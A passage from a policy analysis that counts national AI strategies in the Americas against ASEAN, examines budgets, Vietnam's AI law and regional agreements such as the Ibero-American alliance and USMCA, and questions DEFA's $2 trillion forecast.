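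Nine of these plans are still running. That is a minimum, because other governments were writing strategies in 2025 and some have probably finished.

The United States counts as having a national AI strategy because it has published a plan for the whole country, although the plan differs from the others. The White House released it in July 2025, with more than 90 actions for federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. The plan has no budget of its own, and a later president could drop it as quickly as Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI in January 2025, but the criteria used here don't require a plan to last.

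In the Caribbean, work on AI policy is more common than finished strategies. Jamaica's government set up a task force, which produced recommendations for a national policy, and Trinidad and Tobago has had a ministry with AI in its title since 2025. Task forces and ministries are both common first steps toward a strategy. Several smaller island states have only a handful of officials working on any kind of digital policy.

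### From nine strategies to 17 in a year

Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces the ILIA with the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), a United Nations body. They released the fourth edition on 20 October 2026. According to *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial* (Belaich, 2026), this edition uses 126 indicators to score 20 countries out of 100 points. Chile came first with 71.4, followed by Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67.

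The telecoms news site TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that 85% of the 20 countries in the index, or 17, have a national AI strategy. The United States and Canada bring the total to 19 of the 35 countries in the Americas, even if none of the 13 other states outside the index has one. On that count, the commentary's claim is false.

A year earlier, it would have been true that more than two-thirds of the states in the Americas lacked a national AI strategy. *Governance*, on the index's website (indicelatam.cl), reports that nine of the 19 countries in the 2025 edition had a strategy and seven had none. The other three were presumably in between, for example with a draft under way. Adding the United States and Canada to the nine makes 11 of the region's 35 states, which would have left 24 without a strategy.

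An increase from nine to 17 in a year is surprisingly large. Trinidad and Tobago, new to the index in 2026, could account for one of the eight additional countries, and the three in-between cases could account for three more. At least four other countries had no strategy in 2025 and counted as having one in 2026.

Such a rapid increase is possible. The 2025 edition mentioned continuing efforts in Panama and Venezuela, and governments often copy a neighbour's document. *Regulacion IA* (2025), a November 2025 review of the region's AI policy, names Chile, Brazil, Uruguay and Costa Rica as countries with consolidated policies and puts Peru, Ecuador, Panama, Venezuela and Paraguay in a separate group. If those five all finished their plans by the following autumn, they would explain most of the increase.

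The other possibility is that the index uses a looser standard than the one used here for ASEAN. The 2025 edition scored each country's strategy on 18 points, with separate points for whether a strategy exists, its age, whether the government has updated it, its budget and its means of evaluation. An old document can therefore count as an existing strategy but lose marks for its age.

That matters for Argentina and Mexico, whose plans lapsed years ago. If the 17 include both countries because of those plans, removing them would reduce the total for the Americas from 19 to 17, and the claim that most states lack a strategy would be true again, by one country. If they have new plans, or are among the three countries without a strategy, the total stays at 19.

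The commentary's claim was therefore right in 2025 but is probably out of date now. This is uncertain because the margin is two countries, and a stricter definition of a national AI strategy could eliminate it.

### How the count changes the answer

The choice of region affects the result almost as much as the choice of definition. The index leaves out 13 of the 35 states: Haiti, Nicaragua and 11 small states in or around the Caribbean. These 13 have only about 2% of the region's people but more than a third of its governments, so leaving them out makes strategies look much more common.

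The term "Latin America" by itself usually means the 20 states where people mainly speak Spanish, Portuguese or, in Haiti's case, French and Haitian Creole. The index covers 18 of these, plus Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago. Some results below are ranges because the 85% figure doesn't show which three countries lack a strategy.

| Basis for counting | States in the Americas, of 35 | States in Latin America, of 20 | Share of people in the Americas |
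|---|---|---|---|
| Named plans still running | 9 (26%) | 7 | 67% |
| 2025 index, plus the United States and Canada | 11 (31%) | 8 or 9 | At least 63% |
| 2026 index, plus the United States and Canada | 19 (54%) | 15 to 17 | 78% to 97% |

Measured by population, the claim is false. The United States and Brazil both have strategies and together have about 53% of the people in the Americas, so the claim would be false even if no other country there had one.

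Latin America alone is closer, with seven named plans still running that cover about 48% of its people. Mexico, with 132 million people, has no current government strategy, and adding one would raise the share to 68%. If the 2026 index is right that 17 of its 20 countries have a strategy, the share is at least 65%, whichever three lack one.

On the 2026 count, 54% of states in the Americas have a strategy, compared with 55% in ASEAN. If the index accepts drafts or lapsed plans, this comparison slightly favors the Americas, because the ASEAN figure leaves out Cambodia's draft. The narrowest count, which includes only identifiable plans that are still running, puts ASEAN clearly ahead, with five or six of 11 members against nine of 35 states in the Americas. Much of that gap comes from the Caribbean, which has many very small states. Only two ASEAN members, Brunei and Timor-Leste, have fewer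 than two million people, and neither has a known strategy.

It is much easier to defend the claim that most countries in the Americas lack a funded AI strategy. TeleSemana reports that only Brazil and Colombia, of the 20 countries in the index, have budgets for their strategies, and El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) lists the same two. Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reports a warning from the index that strategies are advancing faster than their funding. Canada has also funded its strategy, with 443 million Canadian dollars for the second phase. That makes three of 35 countries, or a few more at most if any of the small states outside the index have funded theirs.

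### What a strategy with a budget can do

A national AI strategy directs a government's own work. It can name the ministry in charge, set targets, and show universities and companies where public money is likely to go. Parliaments and newspapers can later check the government's progress against it. Whether any of this happens depends on details that a count of strategies doesn't show, such as who has to report on progress and which budget funds the work.

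Brazil has the region's best-funded plan. The government proposed it in July 2024 and published the final version in 2025. It allots about 23 billion reais, then worth around $4 billion, over the years 2024 to 2028:

| Purpose | Billion reais |
|---|---|
| Innovation in companies | 13.8 |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.8 |
| Public services | 1.8 |
| Training and education | 1.2 |
| Early projects with quick results | 0.4 |
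| Regulation and governance | 0.1 |

The infrastructure budget includes a supercomputer that the government wants to rank among the world's most powerful. A research group in Recife that cannot afford thousands of AI chips could apply for time on this public machine instead of having to rent computing power from a foreign cloud company or work on smaller models.

More than half of the headline sum, about 12.7 billion reais, is credit, which companies have to pay back, unlike a grant. A loan can still help a manufacturer that wants to install an AI inspection system but whose bank charges high interest. The total also depends on private firms and later annual budgets, so a future government or congress could spend less.

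Colombia's policy has a much smaller budget than Brazil's, with about 479 billion pesos (roughly $115 million) for 106 actions until 2030. That is around $2 per Colombian, compared with $19 per Brazilian. Singapore announced in 2024 that it would invest more than a billion Singapore dollars in AI over five years, or over $100 per resident. According to TeleSemana, both Latin American budgets are well below those of richer countries.

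It is too early to say how much Brazil's plan has achieved. Brazil has 92% of the computing capacity that the index measured in the region, but TeleSemana also reports that Germany has 29 times as much. Brazil's lead over its neighbours is not evidence that the plan works, because Brazil has the region's largest economy, its companies and universities ran big computers before 2024, and a new supercomputer takes years to buy and install.

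A country can also do well on the index without a dedicated budget for its AI strategy. Chile's strategy has none, yet the country has led all four editions. Its ministries can pay for AI projects from their ordinary budgets, and it already has good internet connections and a specialised research centre, CENIA. But these projects have to compete for money with a ministry's other work, and they are easy to cut because no one has promised a total amount of funding.

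### What happened to Mexico's strategy

Mexico shows how little can remain of a strategy. In March 2018 the government of President Enrique Peña Nieto presented one of the first in the world and the first in Latin America. It had five parts:

- set up a government subcommission on AI
- map how industry and public bodies were using AI
- promote Mexico's role in international discussions
- publish recommendations and consult the public about them
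- work with experts and citizens so that the next government would continue the effort

The fifth part mattered most, and it failed. The strategy came out nine months before the end of Peña Nieto's term. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, from a rival party, took office in December 2018 with a programme of spending cuts and did not adopt it. No law required the new government to keep the subcommission, and the strategy had no fund of its own to keep paying for staff or projects.

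The same thing happened in Argentina a year later, when a government published a ten-year plan shortly before it left office. Both countries' documents stayed online, so a researcher who checked only whether a strategy existed could have kept recording both as successes.

After Mexico's AI strategy ended, companies there kept buying AI systems and universities kept training specialists. The Dominican government has had a strategy since 2023, but Mexico scored higher in the 2026 index, 52 to 45.1, according to Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*. Governance made up only a quarter of the score in the 2025 edition, so a large country can make up for weak policy with more research and industry.

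Business use of AI is also low across the region, even though 85% of countries have a strategy. TeleSemana reports that 27.6% of large companies use AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized ones and 6.8% of small ones. Many of the strategies are new and have had little time to work, but a ministry's plan is unlikely to change how a bakery or a small law firm operates, though it might if it paid for training or made the software cheaper. indicelatam.cl likewise warns that strategies without budgets, indicators and practical plans may become "aspirational documents".

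### Vietnam's AI law and the limits of a strategy

Unlike a law, a national AI strategy cannot impose duties on a private company. Vietnam, which has both, illustrates the difference.

Vietnam's 2021 strategy is mostly a list of national goals. The government wanted the country to rank among the top four in ASEAN and the top 50 in the world for AI by 2030, and to have ten well-known AI brands. It gave ministries tasks to help meet these goals. Officials may have to explain a missed target, but missing one would not break the law.

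The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam was the first ASEAN member to pass a general law on AI. The law divides AI systems into three levels:

- High risk: the system could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, or important public interests.
- Medium risk: it could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-made content.
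- Low risk: everything else.

The supplier classifies its own system before putting it into use and must notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems need risk management, good-quality data, records of how they operate and human oversight. They must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements. An outside body must do this check for some systems, but the supplier can do it for others. Companies must label certain AI-generated images, sound and video, and report serious incidents.

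Suppose a bank in Hanoi uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The 2021 strategy places no obligations on the bank and doesn't protect customers who are turned down. Under the law, the AI system's supplier has to decide which risk level applies and can be held responsible for choosing wrongly. If the government's detailed rules classify credit scoring as high-risk, the supplier has to show that the system meets the requirements, and the bank has to make sure people can supervise it. Either company could be penalized for a violation and could have to compensate a customer it harmed.

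Most AI systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, but those in finance, health and education have 18, which gives the bank until September 2027. Much of the law's effect will also depend on decrees and technical standards, and on whether the ministry has enough specialists to question a supplier's classification. The law could go unused, as a strategy can, but unlike a strategy it gives Vietnamese officials a legal basis for acting against a dangerous system.

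The Philippines has a national AI strategy but relies on older laws for most AI decisions. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) write in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI already affects hiring, credit scoring and public services there. The country's 2024 roadmap gives no remedy to job applicants rejected by an AI system, so they have to turn to privacy, labour or anti-discrimination law.

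In the Americas, some countries passed AI laws before they had a settled strategy. *Regulacion IA* reports that Peru and El Salvador were the first in Latin America with AI laws in force, and that the two laws have quite different aims. Peru's 2023 law promotes AI, and detailed rules added in 2025 restrict risky uses. El Salvador's law is mainly meant to attract developers and investors. Mexico and Argentina, the two countries with lapsed strategies, had the most AI bills between January 2021 and September 2025, but the region as a whole had passed few of its bills.

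If the commentary had been about AI laws, it would have been right about both the Americas and ASEAN. Most ASEAN members do not have an AI law, so there would have been no contrast between the two regions.

Laws can also remove obstacles that a strategy only identifies. Developers in Latin America who want to train a language model on local books and newspapers face legal uncertainty because, as TeleSemana notes, the region lacks specific rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of material. For Latam-GPT, a language model for the region, CENIA and its partners made agreements with the owners of the data, which reduced the legal risk but limited how much text they could use. Even if a government's strategy calls for training models in the country's own languages, a developer who copies a newspaper's archive without permission could still be sued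 until the legislature changes copyright law.

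## What regional agreements on AI do the Americas have?

The Americas have several regional agreements on AI, but none is a binding treaty that covers most of the region's 35 states. Governments and legislators adopted four non-binding texts in 2026. The binding rules on data and source code are in trade agreements with far fewer members, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada.

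### The roadmap and the Asunción resolution

In July 2026 the science news site SciDev.Net reported, in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, that 20 countries had agreed on a regional AI plan. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 states, so 13 did not join. The plan includes a new group of experts to combat disinformation.

The roadmap probably continues the work of earlier ministerial meetings on the ethics of AI. Governments issued a declaration in Santiago in October 2023 and approved an earlier roadmap in Montevideo a year later. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, a regional development bank, helped organise both meetings.

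The roadmap is not legally binding and has no known budget. For example, the expert group could help an election authority recognise a faked recording of a candidate, but only national law could force a website to remove it.

The Asunción resolution of September 2026 seems to have wider support, with signatories from 35 countries, but it was adopted mainly by parliamentarians, not governments. La Nación's *Resolución de Asunción* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, says that "parliamentarians and authorities" signed it on 24 September in Paraguay's Chamber of Deputies. The report doesn't identify the authorities, but calls the event a parliamentary summit and mentions members of congress and diplomatic delegations at the closing ceremony.

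The two organisers were Parlatino, an assembly of legislators from Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Malta-based Global Council for Tolerance and Peace. The United States and Canada do not belong to Parlatino, and the council works with parliaments well beyond the Americas, so the 35 countries are not necessarily the 35 states of the Americas.

The resolution urges states to bring AI into public schools responsibly, teach digital citizenship and prevent disinformation. La Nación overstates the resolution's legal effect when it reports that it also commits the signatory nations to promote laws based on transparency, digital security and fundamental rights. A legislator can introduce a bill at home, but a state normally takes on international obligations through its head of government, foreign minister or someone the government has authorised to sign.

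The resolution could still influence national law, since some of its signatories will vote on AI bills. A new "Observatory for Peace" is meant to monitor the commitments, but it has no announced budget or power to penalise a country that ignores them.

### The Ibero-American alliance

The alliance launched in Madrid on 3 November 2026 is the closest of the four to an agreement on AI development. Twenty countries joined at the launch, and Argentina and Paraguay stayed out, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). The Ibero-American Conference, which is behind the alliance, has 22 members: 19 in Latin America, plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra. The alliance therefore includes 17 of the 35 states in the Americas. The United States, Canada and the English-speaking Caribbean do not belong to the Conference.

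Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes three areas of work:

- **Data:** members create a shared "data space" for AI systems that serve the public interest. It is a network, not a single database, and each country decides what to share and on what terms.
- **Language models:** members develop a common technical base that each country can adapt. They build on existing projects such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and Latam-GPT, and aim to represent Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages better.
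- **Computing:** members match researchers, public bodies and companies that need computing power with machines that already exist. The alliance does not require a new regional computing centre.

The alliance lets Bolivia decide who can use its public documents to train language models. For example, a Bolivian ministry with documents in Aymara, an indigenous language, could let a Chilean laboratory train a model on them but refuse a commercial developer.

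Joining is voluntary. A country that joins is expected to take an active part and make a public contribution, in money or in kind, under common governance rules. ABC Color reports a figure of up to 500,000 euros a year but doesn't specify whether this limit applies to each country or to all of them together. If it applies to each country, 20 members could pay at most 10 million euros a year, less than 2% of the average annual spending in Brazil's national AI plan. That could pay for collecting and cleaning texts in several languages, but not for training a model to compete with the most capable ones. Contributions in kind might be worth more. Spain, for example, has one of Europe's largest supercomputers and could offer time on it.

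Ministers agreed on the alliance the day before a summit of the countries' leaders. Triana (2026) reported in *Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial* that the leaders would receive it for adoption on 4 November. Europa Press's article, published on 12 November, a week after the summit, still described adoption as a future step. The text was probably written earlier, so it is not evidence that the leaders failed to adopt the alliance.

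The ministers also approved regional standards for data protection and for identification in digital government services. DEFA covers data protection and digital identity too, but the Ibero-American standards are expressly non-binding.

### ECLAC's conference in São Paulo

The United Nations' regional commission, ECLAC, and Brazil's science ministry held a ministerial conference in São Paulo on 1 and 2 December 2026. Sociedad Noticias' preview, *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026), lists eight themes, including digital sovereignty, computing and data, AI in production, and AI governance. At the end of the conference, 24 countries approved a digital agenda called eLAC2028 and Brazil took over the presidency, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). Nine of the 33 states in Latin America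 and the Caribbean were not among the 24.

*América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (24 Horas, 2026) reports that the agenda has 36 objectives, covering the infrastructure AI needs and the economic and social changes it brings. Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development, said the region did not need to take part in every stage of making AI. He thought it could do well in applications for industries such as farming, and wanted countries that host data centres to have some control over the data in them.

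Governments have used agendas like this since 2005. ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) lists 38 objectives for the previous agenda, eLAC2026, including six under the heading of innovation, emerging technologies and AI. One of the six is to establish "guidelines and regulations" for AI that protect human rights and reduce bias. Others are to train AI specialists and to share AI models based on open standards.

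Objective 21, the closest to DEFA, is for governments to reduce administrative barriers, bring their rules closer together and integrate digital trade across the region. But it doesn't specify which barriers they should remove or by when, so a government could do very little without clearly failing to meet it.

The ministerial conference evaluates progress on the agenda, and a smaller group of officers supervises the work between meetings. Each country names a contact point, and working groups exchange experience and develop joint projects. ECLAC provides research and administrative support. None of these bodies is responsible for deciding complaints between governments. The agenda also calls for governments to secure enough resources for their digital policies, but its objectives do not include a regional fund.

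eLAC2028 probably works in much the same way, since Sociedad Noticias describes it as setting policy priorities and lines of cooperation. The new agenda may lead to useful joint projects, and Llinás suggested shared computing networks as one. A university that wanted time on a neighbour's supercomputer would still need an agreement with whoever ran the machine.

### Binding rules in trade agreements

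The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, known in the United States as the USMCA, has been in force since July 2020. Its digital trade chapter has no article on AI, but several of its rules affect AI companies:

- The rule on data transfers is much like the CPTPP's, including the test of necessity for restrictions.
- The ban on requiring local servers has no exception of its own for public purposes, unlike the CPTPP's.
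- The source-code rule also protects algorithms expressed in the code, except in specific investigations and legal proceedings.
- Governments must try to publish public data in formats that computers can read, which makes the data easier to use for training.

A company in Monterrey could therefore photograph diseased crops on Mexican farms and train a model on the pictures in Texas. Mexico could not require the company to train the model on Mexican servers as a condition of doing business in the country. Most of the chapter doesn't apply to information that a government holds, as is also the case in ASEAN's agreement with Australia and New Zealand.

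Another article limits the liability of online services for what their users post. It doesn't cover information that the service itself created or developed, so a company whose chatbot invents a criminal record for someone would struggle to rely on it. The governments wrote the article with social networks and review sites in mind, before chatbots became common.

Disputes over these rules go through much the same stages as under ASEAN's procedure, from consultations to a panel and suspended trade benefits. The three governments have used panels several times, for example over Canadian dairy quotas, American rules on car parts and Mexican restrictions on genetically modified maize. ASEAN's members have never used their own panels, so companies have more reason to expect a government to enforce the North American rules.

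Chile founded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with Singapore and New Zealand. When the agreement took effect for Chile in November 2021, it created no obligations between Chile and its neighbours, because the other two members were across the Pacific. Chile also has binding data and source-code rules with Canada, Mexico and Peru through the CPTPP.

Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay signed an agreement on electronic commerce in 2021 as members of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Like ASEAN's 2019 agreement, it covers matters such as data transfers and electronic signatures and has no article on AI.

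### How they compare with DEFA

| Agreement | Members | Legal force | AI content | Funding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American roadmap | 20 countries | Non-binding | Ethics; disinformation | None known | None known |
| Asunción resolution | Parliamentarians and officials from 35 countries | Non-binding | Education; principles for national laws | None known | Monitoring only |
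| Ibero-American alliance | 20 countries, 17 of them in the Americas | Voluntary | Shared data, language models and computing | Up to €500,000 a year, or help in kind | None known |
| eLAC2028 | 24 countries | Non-binding | Infrastructure, use and governance | None known | Probably review by ministers |
| USMCA digital chapter | United States, Mexico, Canada | Binding | No AI article; rules on data, source code and algorithms | None for AI | Panels and trade retaliation |
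| DEPA | Chile, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea | Binding | Promotion of ethical frameworks | None for AI | Arbitration, but not on data transfers or server location |
| DEFA | 11 ASEAN states | Binding once in force, due in May 2027 | Cooperation, according to public descriptions | None known for AI | Probably ASEAN's dispute procedure; AI may be exempt |

DEFA is unusual in being a binding treaty that covers all the members of a regional organisation. The USMCA covers only three of the 35 states in the Americas, although about half of the region's people live in them. The USMCA's rules on data and source code may be stricter than DEFA's.

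The Ibero-American alliance offers more than DEFA to a laboratory that wants to build a language model. It has plans for shared data and computing, and at least a little money, while the public descriptions of DEFA contain no comparable programme. But the alliance places no treaty obligation on its members, so any that disliked the terms could leave or contribute nothing.

### Why the Americas have no equivalent

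The reports on these agreements do not directly explain why the Americas have no treaty like DEFA, but they suggest some reasons, including political disagreement. According to 24 Horas, Llinás wants Latin America to speak "with one voice" on AI in international forums despite its ideological differences. Argentina shows how a change of government can affect cooperation. According to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023), Argentina joined 11 other countries in Europe and Latin America in November 2023 in promising to bring their AI policies and rules closer together. Javier Milei became president the next month, and three years later Argentina stayed out of the Madrid alliance. None of the reports gives the government's reasons.

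Latin American governments also discuss AI cooperation largely in terms of digital sovereignty, meaning control over their data and less dependence on foreign suppliers. This is more compatible with the Ibero-American data space, where each country sets its own terms, than with a treaty that would stop a government from keeping companies' data inside the country.

Brazil, the largest economy in Latin America, also wants to keep its choice of partners open. In July 2026, it was one of 29 countries that signed the founding document of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. The government has said that Brazil should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western, according to *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

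These reasons are plausible but incomplete, because they mostly apply to Southeast Asia too. ASEAN includes one-party states, monarchies and electoral democracies, and its members trade heavily with both China and the United States. Indonesia and Vietnam restrict data transfers but still signed DEFA.

The difference in institutions is more convincing. ASEAN's economic ministers regularly negotiate treaties for the whole bloc, with support from a secretariat. ECLAC's conference adopts agendas, and the United States is not a member of it, having attended in 2024 only as a member of ECLAC. Even on digital trade, eLAC2026 called for coordination, rather than a single negotiation, among the region's existing "organizations, institutions and regional integration mechanisms", which have different members and rules.

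## Is a regional trade agreement a good place for AI rules?

A trade agreement can get governments to accept one another's product tests, but it is a poor tool for controlling the most dangerous AI systems. The public descriptions of DEFA don't suggest that it does either, so the case for regional AI rules rests partly on what ASEAN could add later. The more common argument for DEFA, that it could double the region's digital economy, depends on a forecast that consultants made before the negotiations began.

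### Are regional talks faster?

The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (September 2026) argues in favour of regional rules on the grounds that rivalry between the superpowers has stalled global talks, while small groups such as ASEAN can still agree. It also argues that rules are followed when they come with access to a market, because breaking them then has consequences.

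DEFA gives only mixed support to the claim about speed:

| Talks | Participants | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on e-commerce | About 90 members | January 2019 | Text in July 2024 | 66 months |
| DEFA | 11 states by the end | September 2023 | Signed November 2026 | 38 months |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 57 states | April 2022 | Open for signature September 2024 | 29 months |
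| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 states | Proposed July 2025 | Signed July 2026 | 12 months |

DEFA was much quicker to negotiate than the WTO talks, which cover the most similar subjects. But the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, which the United States and Japan helped write, took less time than DEFA, partly because it lets each state decide how to apply it to private companies. WAICO, a body that China proposed, was quicker still, but its founding agreement sets up an organisation, and no public account describes rules in it for AI companies. Four cases can't prove much, but light obligations seem to speed up a treaty at least as much as a small membership does.

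A treaty also has to keep up with AI after governments sign it. The Boston Consulting Group's *Study on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2024) notes that earlier agreements lagged on AI because governments did not fully understand how to govern it. It suggests broad principles and regular reviews, such as the CPTPP's review every five years. AI changes a lot in five years. The United Nations University points out that a safety protocol at a major laboratory can influence AI development sooner than a treaty that took years to negotiate.

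A treaty is better suited to matters that change slowly, such as which agency must answer another country's questions or whether a foreign test report has legal standing. Technical thresholds can go in an annex that officials can update without another ratification.

### Does market access give the rules force?

The European Union's AI Act gets much of its force from control over market access. A company that breaks the Act can lose the right to sell its system to about 450 million people. ASEAN's market has more people, though they are poorer on average. DEFA obliges governments to open their markets, but no official has said that companies must meet an AI safety standard in return.

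A trade rule mostly puts pressure on governments that regulate too much rather than too little. If Vietnam made every foreign chatbot wait a year for a safety check, Singapore could object that this was a trade barrier, but it would have no grounds for complaint under a treaty of this kind if Laos had no safety checks at all.

ASEAN has used trade rules to make products safer. Its members apply a common directive on cosmetics that lists banned and restricted ingredients, so a shampoo maker can use one formula across the region. Under a 2002 arrangement on electrical equipment, they also accept test reports from one another's approved laboratories.

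The same approach could work for some AI systems, and this is the most convincing part of the Lowy Institute's argument. An approved laboratory in Singapore might test a loan-scoring system for bias, and Vietnam's regulator might accept the report. The developer would have a commercial reason to have the system tested, because one test would open more than one market.

AI would be harder to test than cosmetics. A chemist can measure the mercury in a face cream, but a credit model that is fair to different ethnic groups in Singapore may not be fair in Vietnam, where the groups and the banks' records are different. The developer may also change the model a month after the test. ASEAN's working group on AI would first have to agree on tests, which it has so far only proposed to explore.

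Another Lowy Institute article expresses more doubt about regional rules, because ASEAN has "limited regional enforcement powers". This is a fair objection to DEFA too, since its AI provisions may be exempt from a dispute procedure that members have never used.

### Should ASEAN have a separate treaty on AI?

In Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, the Philippine commentator Kyle Dane Ballogan calls for a binding ASEAN agreement on AI, arguing that voluntary guides leave oversight uneven because some members lack money, institutions or skills. The proposed agreement would borrow risk categories, penalties, technical help and phased deadlines from the EU's AI Act.

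The best reason for such a treaty is that some harms cross borders. If someone in one member country makes a fake recording of a candidate in another, the second country can't easily investigate that person. A treaty could oblige the first country to help.

The European model would be difficult to copy. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU has an AI Office to enforce its rules. ASEAN has no such office, and no court that can hear a case against a company. Ballogan dates the adoption of the EU's AI Act to 2021, but the European Commission only proposed it that year. The EU took three more years to pass it, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

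Ballogan's example of a binding ASEAN treaty, the 2002 agreement on haze from forest fires, is not encouraging either. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014, so for over a decade the treaty did not bind the country whose behaviour mattered most. Severe haze returned in 2015 and 2019.

A narrower treaty would be more realistic. Members could define a serious AI incident and promise to tell any affected neighbour within a fixed number of days. Each country would need one contact point, but there would be no need for a regional regulator, and a missed deadline would be easy to identify. Ballogan hoped the Philippines would begin work on a regional law in 2026 and Singapore would continue it in 2027. Neither country is known to have started negotiating such a law, and Singapore's announced plans for its year as chair are about aligning approaches and sharing tools.

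Others would judge DEFA by how well its members respond to AI's risks. China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) attributes this view to analysts, but the article's clearest support for it comes from one of them, Catherine Setiawan, a researcher for an index of responsible AI. She wants strong data protection, clear accountability for online platforms and better consumer protection. DEFA could help with part of this, since it covers data and consumers.

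The agreement would deal poorly with another risk raised in the article, the electricity and water that data centres use. According to Reuters' *Southeast Asia digital sales set to rise by 17% in 2026* (2026), the region's data-centre capacity rose from 4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 5.8 gigawatts by mid-2026. Energy is not among the nine subjects on ASEAN's list. This is a reason to deal with data centres elsewhere, though not necessarily a failure of a digital trade treaty.

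### Would more rulebooks raise costs?

Companies that sell AI systems abroad already have many rules to follow. Fritz and Giardini, who work on a database of digital regulation, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year. They found that governments mostly agree on principles but apply them differently, and warn that companies may stay out of some markets entirely. Small countries are most at risk, because a developer that would earn very little in Brunei or Laos has little reason to pay for a separate legal review there.

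Regional rules can raise or lower these costs, depending on whether they replace national rules. Suppose each of the 11 ASEAN states has its own AI law. A company that sells a recruitment tool in all of them and in the EU then has 12 sets of rules to follow. A single ASEAN law would reduce that to two if it replaced the national laws, but raise it to 13 if it were added to them. If members only promised to cooperate, as DEFA's AI provisions appear to do, the number would stay at 12.

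Most ASEAN members have no AI law yet, so the real number is lower for now. The lack of laws also makes early cooperation more useful, because it is easier for a ministry to adjust a draft than to ask parliament to change a law that companies already follow. The magazine Diplomatic Courier argues that bodies such as ASEAN are better placed than national governments or global forums to lower compliance costs. That could become true, but there is little evidence for it from DEFA so far.

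Rules are also only one reason companies hesitate to use AI. Bain & Company says that fragmented regulation in the region raises compliance costs, and that AI is expensive to introduce where wages are low. Common rules would not make AI cheaper than labour in low-wage cities such as Phnom Penh.

Governments may not need to align their laws, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge. It studied 327 documents on AI from ASEAN and three other international groups and concluded that different tools can achieve similar results, such as preventing bias. Its full report (2026) contrasts the EU's reliance on legal compliance with ASEAN's more flexible methods.

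The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because official documents and press releases show which methods governments chose but not whether, for example, a bank in Jakarta discriminates less than one in Paris. The idea is still useful for trade because two countries can accept each other's checks without having identical laws, as ASEAN's members do for electrical goods.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is more relaxed about fragmentation, and predicts that companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules will shape AI's future. Those are likely to be large companies with lawyers in several countries. ASEAN says it wants DEFA to help small firms, which are the least able to navigate incompatible rules.

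### Where the $2 trillion comes from

Officials say the region's digital economy will reach about $1 trillion by 2030 on current trends, and that DEFA could double this. Both figures come from a 2023 study that the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) prepared with support from the Australian government. Ministers endorsed the study that August, and Singapore's economic development agency was already citing the $2 trillion figure then (EDB, 2023). Formal negotiations had not yet begun, so the estimate can't reflect what the governments eventually signed.

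BCG compared three possible outcomes for 2030:

| Scenario | What drives growth | Digital economy | "Digital penetration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DEFA | Existing market forces | $1–1.1 trillion | 14–15% |
| Baseline DEFA | Cross-border trade, payments and cybersecurity | $1.4–1.6 trillion | 19–22% |
| "North Star" DEFA | The same, plus cooperation on data, new technology and talent | $1.9–2.0 trillion | 26–28% |

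The $2 trillion figure therefore applies to the most ambitious version of the agreement. BCG had recommended free movement of commercial data, a ban on demanding source code except in investigations, and preferential treatment for scarce digital workers. It is not known whether DEFA goes that far. The first projects that officials have suggested, such as payment systems, are closer to the baseline. If members carry out only projects like these, BCG's figure is $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

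The forecasting method is hard to assess because the public summaries name data suppliers such as Oxford Economics, Gartner and IDC but contain no equations or growth assumptions. The 2024 version also labels the figures "preliminary". BCG reviewed more than 30 agreements, consulted governments and surveyed over 2,000 small firms to develop its recommendations.

BCG's forecast appears to show more of the same economy becoming digital, rather than DEFA making the region $1 trillion richer. For example, a shop that moved its sales online would add to the digital economy even if it sold no more than before. If "digital penetration" means the digital economy's share of GDP, then $1 trillion at 14% and $2 trillion at 28% both imply a total economy of about $7.1 trillion. The midpoints of all three scenarios give nearly the same total.

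The implied total is also high. ASEAN's GDP was roughly $4 trillion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 10% a year in dollar terms to exceed $7 trillion by 2030.

### Do the two forecasts measure the same thing?

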